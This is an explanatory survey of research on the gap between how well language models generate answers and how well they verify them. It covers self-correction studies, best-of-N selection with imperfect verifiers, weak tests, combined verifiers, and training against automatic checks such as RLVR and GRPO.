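Razin and colleagues call a model a verifier with margin δ if every right answer scores at least δ more than every wrong one. A model can meet this definition without being good at producing right answers. We can build one by multiplying the old probability of each right answer by exp(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling lowers every score by the same amount, so right answers still score exactly δ more than wrong ones. The total probability of a right answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 2.7 if δ equals β. A model that used to solve a problem once in a million attempts would then solve it fewer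 than three times in a million, but would still tell every right answer from every wrong one.

The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, but ordinary training might never find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained a model with a billion parameters on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding one is among the hardest problems in NP, but checking one takes a single pass along the route. Each training example contained a network, a correct route and an incorrect one. On new networks, the model scored the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When prompted to write a route itself, it never produced a correct one, even for the networks it had trained on.

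The gap is striking, but it comes from training a model specially to compare routes with a simple definition. A general-purpose model given an unfamiliar problem has had no such training.

### Judging its own mistakes

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that models might instead be better at producing work than at understanding it. They suggested that people usually have to understand expert work before they can produce it, but that models may not, because they learn by reproducing it. In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, and then said that the friends had sketched only one design.

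West and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten of them, at least one of the models did better than people at writing an answer but worse at picking the right answer from a list. Success at picking depended heavily on the wrong answers in the list. GPT-4 always picked the correct summary of a news article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but did so only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

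The paradox compares models with people, so it doesn't show that a model judges worse than it produces, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of such a negative generation-verification gap. A model could choose answers more accurately than it writes them and still fit the paradox, if people were even better at choosing. Both models are also several generations old. The finding about subtle errors is still useful, because the errors that a verifier most needs to catch are seldom obvious.

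Studies of self-correction come closer to testing a model's judgment of its own work. In these studies, a model tries to improve an answer without being told whether it is right. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it, and fixing it. A positive gap in Song and colleagues' sense requires only detection, so a model could have a positive gap and still fail to correct itself. The study also found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors about 1.6 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. It suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors, which seems plausible. But the comparison doesn't show that the weaker models are better judges, because each model was correcting different errors.

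Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, avoided this difficulty by giving a model the same error in two ways. In one version, the user says that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same words appear as the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average over 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%, and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%. These models had the knowledge to correct the error but often didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the problem to the training examples for ordinary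 chat models, which rarely show anyone going back to correct a mistake.

Most of these errors were planted, though. When Tsui showed models their own natural mistakes but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. So presentation explains much of the failure to correct planted errors, but relatively little of the failure to correct natural ones. The remaining failures may occur because the model lacks the knowledge to correct the error.

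### Hard problems and strong generators

How well a model checks an answer also depends on the problem and on which model wrote it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without an answer key.

The models rejected more correct answers on harder problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they were judging, so when theirs was wrong, they rejected a correct answer. On one set of hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of these false negatives. Checking this way loses the advantage of a task that is easy to check, because the verifier solves the problem again.

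Wrong answers from stronger generators were harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model that overlooks a case early on usually reasons consistently from there to a wrong answer. If both generators are right half the time and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers, the formula for the gap gives 25 points for the weak generator and 3 for the strong one.

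A better verifier helps with only some problems. On problems of medium difficulty, the models' accuracy as judges rose almost in line with their accuracy as solvers. On hard mathematics problems, their accuracy as judges levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Song and colleagues had found a similar pattern in older models, where the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator. If generators and verifiers improve together, these effects oppose each other, and neither study shows that the gap must grow.

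### Which gaps remain in newer models

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gain little from checking their own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured the gap much as Song and colleagues did. The gap was close to zero when Qwen3 and DeepSeek's reasoning models judged their own work. Older models such as Llama 3 gained more.

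Lu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models have already checked their answers. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older families. Counting phrases is weak evidence, since a model can write "let me check" without checking. But *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found that extra rounds of self-correction helped reasoning models little and took a lot of time. A reasoning model may therefore have no gap because it has already checked its answer, whereas a very small model has none because it can't check.

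A larger gap remains when one model checks another from a different family. In Lu and colleagues' tests, stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models, and slightly less likely to accept those from unrelated models. Checking helped less when the two models' answers were more alike. This favours using a separate verifier, but it also means the gap depends on the pair of models and not on either one alone.

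Models also recognise some facts that they can't reliably recall, though this gap is smaller than it looks. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Google, on events from 2002 to 2024. They asked for closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, which many publications report, scores of NBA basketball games, which fewer report, and winning lottery numbers, which hardly anybody discusses afterwards. The pattern resembled the one for invented facts. The models could both recall and recognise the best-known facts, recognise but not reliably recall those in between, and do neither for the most obscure.

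Across the three subjects, GPT 5.4 averaged 0.45 on open questions and 0.73 on judging proposed answers, and the largest Gemini 3 model averaged 0.65 and 0.83. Guessing could explain both differences, because a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an open one. A model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed at the rest would score about 0.73 at judging, and one that knew 65% would score about 0.83. These match the actual scores, so on average neither model showed any sign of recognising more answers than it could recall. The same arithmetic accounts for most of the wider gaps that Davidson and colleagues report for smaller versions of Gemini 3.

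For facts in between, such as the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 judged answers better than its recall would predict. It recalled the score half the time, so if it judged those games correctly and guessed on the rest, it would be right 75% of the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. If two friends disagree about such a game and one of them is right, the model should accept only the right friend's score about 70% of the time and only the wrong friend's about 2% of the time. A vague memory of the game may be enough for this, because the wrong scores were up to ten points off.

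More reasoning did not improve recall. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it accepted more right answers (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (61%, down from 64%). The models also had trouble with outdated facts. When asked whether a song had held a given place in the American music charts in a given week, they were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later.

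## Choosing among many answers with a verifier

A verifier can improve a language model's results without training the model further. The simplest method is best-of-N selection, in which a system gives the generator the same question N times. The answers differ because the generator writes partly at random. The verifier scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Each question takes more computation this way, because the system must generate N answers instead of one and check them all.

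The method succeeds only if at least one answer is right and the verifier picks a right one. Generating more answers always makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it can do little to help the verifier pick a right one.

### How the verifier limits the result

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one right answer is

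1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that is right 5% of the time has about a 96% chance of producing at least one right answer in 64 attempts.

Now take a verifier that simply accepts or rejects each answer. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. As in the formula for the generation-verification gap, the share of accepted answers that are right is

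p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

With p = 0.05 and a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.1 gives 0.045/0.14, or 32%. An FPR of 0.01 gives 83%.

If the errors are independent, more attempts don't raise this share. Each accepted answer has the same 32% chance of being right, whether the verifier accepts one answer or fifty. Extra attempts only make it likelier that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers and fails if there are none. If the verifier accepts a share s of all answers, and a share c of the accepted ones are right, the chance of returning a right answer is

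c × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The table works this out for the two verifiers above.

| Attempts | At least one right answer (%) | Right answer returned, FPR 0.1 (%) | Right answer returned, FPR 0.01 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 16 | 56.0 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| 64 | 96.2 | 32.1 | 80.3 |
| 256 | 100.0 | 32.1 | 82.6 |

Accepted answers are less likely to be right on hard problems. When a verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by the verifier's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate (TPR/FPR), which is 90 for the better verifier. If the model solves a problem half the time, the odds go from 1:1 to 90:1, and about 99% of accepted answers are right. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the odds go from 1:99 to 90:99, and fewer than half are right.

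The first formula also overestimates the success rate across a whole set of problems, because some are much harder than others. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, is right on 27% of its attempts at MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

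A verifier that gives scores can do better than one that only accepts or rejects, since the system can pick the answer with the highest score. Accuracy is then limited by the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores. If the highest scores go to wrong answers, the result can also be worse than with a verifier that only accepts or rejects.

### From whole answers to single steps

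In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used verifiers to choose among answers to school arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more answers, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. They suggested that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly. They also got better results from a large generator with a small verifier than from a small generator with a large verifier, and suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

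Those verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. To make good use of the labellers' time, they favoured solutions that their current verifier rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The finished verifier estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. For example, ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%.

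The verifier that learned from steps picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. It also chose among 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent exams, and was right on 72.9% of them. On the same questions, a verifier that had learned from final answers was right 63.8% of the time, and majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, was right 61.3% of the time. The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using the large step verifier in place of human labellers. Learning from steps still worked clearly better.

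Checking steps can also save computation, because the generator can abandon a bad start. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. A model writes a string of D digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the string of all zeros is right. If the verifier checks only complete strings, the model writes D × 2^D digits on average before it gets the right one, or about 21 million when D is 20. If a perfect verifier checks each digit as it is written and the model redraws the wrong ones, the model writes only 2D digits on average, or 40. No real step verifier is perfect, and one false rejection can throw away a good start.

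### Answers found and answers recognised

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. With 100 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 82.9% of MATH problems had at least one right answer, and with 10,000, 98.44% did. The researchers tried to pick out the right answers by majority voting, with a reward model (a model that has learned to score answers), and with a vote weighted by those scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers, the biggest improvement in any method's success rate was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems.

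Voting can't benefit from rare right answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers are right and 3,000 agree on the same mistake, voting picks the mistake, and drawing another 10,000 answers won't change that.

The results were much better where tests could check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one passed the tests for 56% of them. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. But these were the same tests the benchmark uses to score fixes, and a programmer with a new bug usually doesn't have such tests.

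The gap between finding right answers and recognising them is also smaller than it looks. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that many solutions to AIME problems reach the right number by wrong reasoning. When people graded the solutions by hand, the gap shrank. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 10,000 random guesses would almost certainly include it. The effect seems smaller on easy problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that matched the answer key for school arithmetic problems, and more than 90% used sound reasoning.

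### When the tests are weak

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much imperfect tests limit this method. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with a few tests each, and later versions that add many more tests. They generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and the larger sets determined which of the accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

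Accepted programs were wrong more often when weaker models wrote them. For many of these models, even an accepted program was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. More attempts, however cheap, can't make such a model as accurate as GPT-4o unless somebody writes better tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized mistakes. A right program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost up to eight, and finding no passing program earned nothing. When the penalty for a mistake was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. This is because easy tasks yield a right program within a few attempts, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. The exact limit depends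 on how weak HumanEval's tests are, but the same thing will happen wherever tasks vary in difficulty and the tests miss some errors.

Iyengar found a pattern in the same data that seems to contradict this. Wrong programs from stronger models passed the tests more often, at 31% for GPT-4o against 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. But Stroebl and colleagues used the other false positive rate, the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose the tests accept every right program and pass wrong ones at these two rates. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, the strong model makes so many fewer errors that only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong, against 12% of the weak model's, even though its errors are harder to catch.

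### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several mediocre verifiers can produce a good one if they make different mistakes. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, an answer it accepts is right 32% of the time. If a second verifier has the same acceptance rates and its errors are independent of the first's, an answer that both accept is right 81% of the time. If the two always make the same errors, the second adds nothing.

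*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system built on this idea. Weaver combines 33 freely available reward models and model judges, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their accuracy varies widely, so a plain average gives bad verifiers too much influence, but finding the right weights normally requires many answers already marked right or wrong. Weaver turns each score into a yes or no, drops the least useful verifiers, and estimates the error rates of the rest from how often they agree with one another. It needs marked answers for only 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often the generator is right.

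The generator, Llama 3.3 70B, answered every question 100 times. The table gives the average accuracy over four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4 |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 69.1 |
| Majority voting | 72.2 |
| Weaver | 87.7 |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9 |

Weaver thus closed most of the gap between voting and a perfect verifier, and slightly beat the 86.7% that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored with a single answer per question. But it needed 3,300 checks per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a small model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined scores. They report that it kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using less than a thousandth of the compute for checking.

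The method works better on some tasks than others. Iyengar used Weaver's published scores to choose among answers from the older Llama 3.1 70B. The top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH, but only about 43% of the time on 646 graduate-level science questions, where using a single judge picked at random worked better.

### More answers or more checking

Computation used to check an answer could instead produce another answer. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using the same amount of computation, which are producing as many answers as possible and taking a majority vote, or producing fewer answers and having a model write out several checks of each. In the main experiment a check could be twice as long as an answer, so producing S answers and checking each V times takes as much computation as producing S(1 + 2V)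 answers. Producing 32 answers and checking each 32 times takes as much as producing 2,080 answers.

Singhi and colleagues found that checking looked better than voting when both methods had the same number of answers, but voting did better at most compute budgets once the computation used for checking was included. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, checking needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Checking helped most on the hardest problems. They also found that the number of answers should grow faster than the number of checks per answer as the budget increases. They estimate that a budget 100 times larger calls for about 14 times as many answers and 6 times as many checks per answer.

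The comparison changes when checking takes less compute. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to score answers without writing anything. Scoring 32 answers added 2% to the compute used to produce them, while having a larger model write out one check of each added about 155%. On the 2025 AIME, a single answer was right 51.9% of the time. Taking the highest-scoring of 32 answers (best-of-N selection) gave 60.8%, majority voting gave 66.6%, and a vote weighted by the scores gave 68.8%. Best-of-N did worse than voting here because a single wrong answer with a high score could win. Written checks did better than the scores only when the compute budget exceeded the amount needed to produce about 35 answers.

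A good verifier helps most when the right answer is in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When the 32 answers to a puzzle were a mix of right and wrong, majority voting chose a wrong one 24.7% of the time, while a trained verifier did so 3.1% of the time. Countdown serves mainly to test the method, since a short program can check an answer by doing the arithmetic.

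Repeating a check may add little, because judges tend to repeat their mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong MATH answers passed at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one changed MATH results by at most 0.3 points, but added up to 4.8 points on the science questions. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), letting gpt-oss-120B think longer raised its score for judging steps in hard mathematics from 61 to 75 out of 100. Drawing up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller model barely helped.

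Results also depend on what the verifier looks at. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) found that a larger pool of answers can make a model better at checking them, because differences between answers point to possible errors. By generating many answers and checking them itself, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed OpenAI's o1-Preview. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) found that a system that chose which intermediate steps to check solved 55.2% of MATH problems with about 45 checks per problem, while one that checked everything solved 45.0% with 64.

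A simpler alternative is to let the model think longer the first time. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) calls the comparison with this alternative the most important in its experiments, and warns that a second look can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

With so many exceptions, no fixed rule for dividing the budget is reliable. Iyengar instead measures the generator and verifier on a small sample of problems with known answers, then calculates the division from those measurements. On new problems, the best version of this method came within 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one case.

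### What a noisy score is worth

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculated how much a noisy verifier loses in a simple model. Each answer has a true quality and a verifier's score. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Quality can then be written as

quality = ρ × score + noise

where the noise is independent of the score. Choosing the highest score doesn't affect the noise, which still averages zero, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is ρ times the expected highest score. For a perfect verifier, ρ is 1. A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gets half the possible gain, whatever N is. In a simulation with 4,096 answers, it got 50.2%.

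A verifier that loses half the gain wastes most of the answers, because each further gain takes many more answers. The best of 4,096 answers is about 3.6 standard deviations above average, so half the gain is about 1.8. A perfect verifier would reach 1.8 with fewer than 20 answers.

Real scores don't have to follow this model. In Reddy and Karmakar's test with short computer programs, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 got only 32% of the possible gain at N = 4,096. Real model judges with a correlation of just 0.12 got 74% at N = 32, because they ranked the best answers well even though their scores were poor overall. In a smaller experiment with programs, the quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell, much as Cobbe and colleagues had seen beyond 400. Extra answers helped more when the judge was better in every experiment, but correlation alone doesn't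 predict how much.

### Selection in current systems

Reasoning models do some of their checking inside a single long answer. DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs, searches over many candidate proofs with a model judge. Some coding agents, such as R2E-Gym and CodeMonkeys, make several attempts at the same bug and choose among them using a model judge or tests written by a model.

Iyengar's results for R2E-Gym's agent show that the best way to use a verifier depends on the number of attempts. The agent fixed 32.5% of 492 real bugs in one attempt. Discarding every fix that the verifier rated less than 50% likely to be right lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some good fixes and the agent had no second attempt to fall back on. With two attempts, discarding only the worst fixes helped, and with four or more, a stricter standard worked better.

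Systems can also save computation by stopping at the first answer the verifier accepts. In a simulation on programming contest problems, stopping early used 5% to 25% less computation, with about the same success rate. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The gain was small because the models never solved most of these problems, however often they tried. Agents face the same limit. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 systems all failed to fix the same 26 of 500 bugs, so even a perfect verifier would have had no correct fix to choose for those bugs.

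## Training a model against an automatic check

The second premise is that developers can train AI to do whatever a machine can check, which makes the results cheap to produce. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the generator, so it needs a verifier for every new question. Training uses the verifier's scores to change the generator. If this works, the model gives better answers on the first attempt, even to questions without an answer key.

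### Wei's law and Karpathy's version

Wei calls the premise "verifier's law". It says that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

1. *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. *Speed*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
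3. *Scale*: a computer can check many solutions at once.
4. *Low noise*: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. *Continuous reward*: the check can rank solutions to the same problem.

A neural network learns through a very large number of small adjustments. Wei argues that a task with these properties allows many adjustments, each based on a lot of information. He thinks this is why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical world. A trial of a new diet gives one result after several years, while a computer can check thousands of sums in a second.

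Karpathy argues that the best sign that AI will take over a job is that a machine can check the result. In the 1980s, the best sign that computers would take over a job was that somebody could write exact instructions for it, as with typing or bookkeeping. How far an AI can practise a task now depends on whether it can start a new attempt, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. He therefore expects AI to advance quickly in mathematics and code, possibly beyond the top experts, and to lag in creative and strategic work.

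Being able to start again is not on Wei's list, but it matters for some tasks. For example, the price a negotiator obtains is easy to measure, but nobody can replay the same negotiation a thousand times with the same person. The model must also sometimes succeed before training starts, an important condition that is on neither list.

### One training step

A common procedure for RLVR is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second model to estimate what score to expect. GRPO saves that expense by comparing each score with the average for all the model's answers to the same question, as in the earlier example with 16 replies. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread:

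advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. The scores are two 1s and six 0s, so the average is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

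The program then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, but it limits how much the model can change in one step. If the limit is 20%, raising a right answer's probability to more than 20% above its previous value brings no further gain. Many versions also penalize the model for differing from a reference copy. The improved model then answers other questions, and the process repeats.

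Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare results, as the table shows for groups of eight.

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a question when its eight answers are all wrong or all right, because every advantage is zero. This happens often with very hard or very easy problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets all eight answers wrong in 92% of groups, and one that solves it 99% of the time gets all eight right equally often. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are uniform, so most of the learning comes from problems of medium difficulty. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant called DAPO that discards uniform groups. Larger groups also help,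 since a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 47% chance of getting at least one of 64 answers right.

### From Tülu 3 to FrontierMath

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Its developers collected 29,946 prompts with automatic checks. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with a constraint that a program could test. A correct reply earned 10 points and any other earned none. Training on each kind of prompt improved the score on the matching test, but the average over all the developers' tests did not always rise, and it tended to fall when training moved the model far from its starting point.

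*DeepSeek-R1* describes training on a much larger scale. The first model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps and produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, more than five million answers in all. This training raised its AIME score to 77.9%, and taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches. The paper concludes, much as Wei did, that machines trained this way could surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate effectively.

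Google's AlphaEvolve uses an automatic check to improve programs without training the model that writes them. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. A language model proposes changes to some of the best programs so far, the evaluator scores the results, and the best of these join the pool for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also keeps some variety in the pool, for example by dividing it into separate "islands".

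One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. This satisfies all five of his conditions, because a program can confirm that the small hexagons fit without overlapping and measure the large one. Google's AlphaEvolve only has to solve that one problem, whereas a trained model has to do well on problems it hasn't seen. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve has also improved data-centre scheduling and circuit design. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's own models.

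People still had to do a lot of work to set up the check. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When the research organization Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of the problems, and scores have risen rapidly since then. Wei's law would predict this rise, but the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from training against checks. Newer models can also differ from older ones in their size, their training text and how long they reason before answering.

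### Why models can learn more from a check than from examples

Developers could instead train a model to imitate worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* gives one reason not to rely on this: human solutions often leave out the steps where the writer reconsidered or checked something. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general reason.

Developers often ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model on these comparisons, and then train the language model against the reward model. The reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that was not in the comparisons, so training the language model directly on the comparisons should work just as well. Swamy and colleagues proved that it does under idealized assumptions. They set out to explain why, in practice, training with a reward model usually gives better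 results.

To find out why, the researchers used both methods to train models to summarize posts, with the same human comparisons, starting model, training algorithm and settings. The direct method trained the language model on the comparisons. The indirect method first trained a reward model on them. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post and learned from a new comparison between the ones the reward model rated best and worst. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the indirect method's summaries more often, by about 10 to 12 percentage points across the different amounts of data the researchers tried.

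The difference didn't come from extra training steps, because the number of steps was the same. Nearly tripling the number of posts in the indirect method barely helped, which counts against the idea that it works by supplying more examples.

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good verifier is often simpler than a good generator, so a model can learn it from less data. Training against the verifier then narrows the search to generators that score well on a simple verifier. In their maze example, a few comparisons between good and bad routes are enough to learn that a route should reach the exit without passing through walls. Learning directly which way to turn would take examples from every part of the maze. They also found that reward models much smaller than the generator chose summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

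If this explanation is correct, the advantage should disappear when the verifier is no simpler than the generator. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, writing one took almost no planning, and the advantage shrank to about one point. They then scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many words from a human-written summary appear in the same order. A verifier needs the human summary to predict this score accurately, and a generator that had the summary could copy it. The indirect method gave no advantage in this test.

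These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them. But they used small models on one kind of task, and the verifier was a learned reward model. The argument should be stronger when the verifier is an answer key, which no model has to learn, but Swamy and colleagues did not test that case. They say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

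### New ability or greater reliability

Even if training against a check works well, it might only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after RLVR. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts.

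The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the Minerva benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than the trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

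Training can improve a model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduce its chance of solving a problem in many attempts, if the training concentrates on problems the model already solves fairly often. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. If training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%, the model's average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but its chance of solving the harder problem within 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%.

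Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The pattern was also the same in programming, where it is hard to pass the tests by guessing.

By contrast, a small model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts. This doesn't contradict Swamy and colleagues, who compared two ways of using the same data, whereas these solutions added knowledge from a much stronger model. But it does mean that training against a check isn't always the best method when a better model is available to copy.

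Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR methods of the time did not produce new reasoning abilities. They left open whether larger training runs, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction would produce them.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. Training usually draws only 8 or 16 answers to each problem. If one of eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

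1 − (7/8)^256

which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make other solutions rarer. Ordinary RLVR therefore spends most of its effort where this measure can only stay the same or fall.

Their own training run fits this account. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable.

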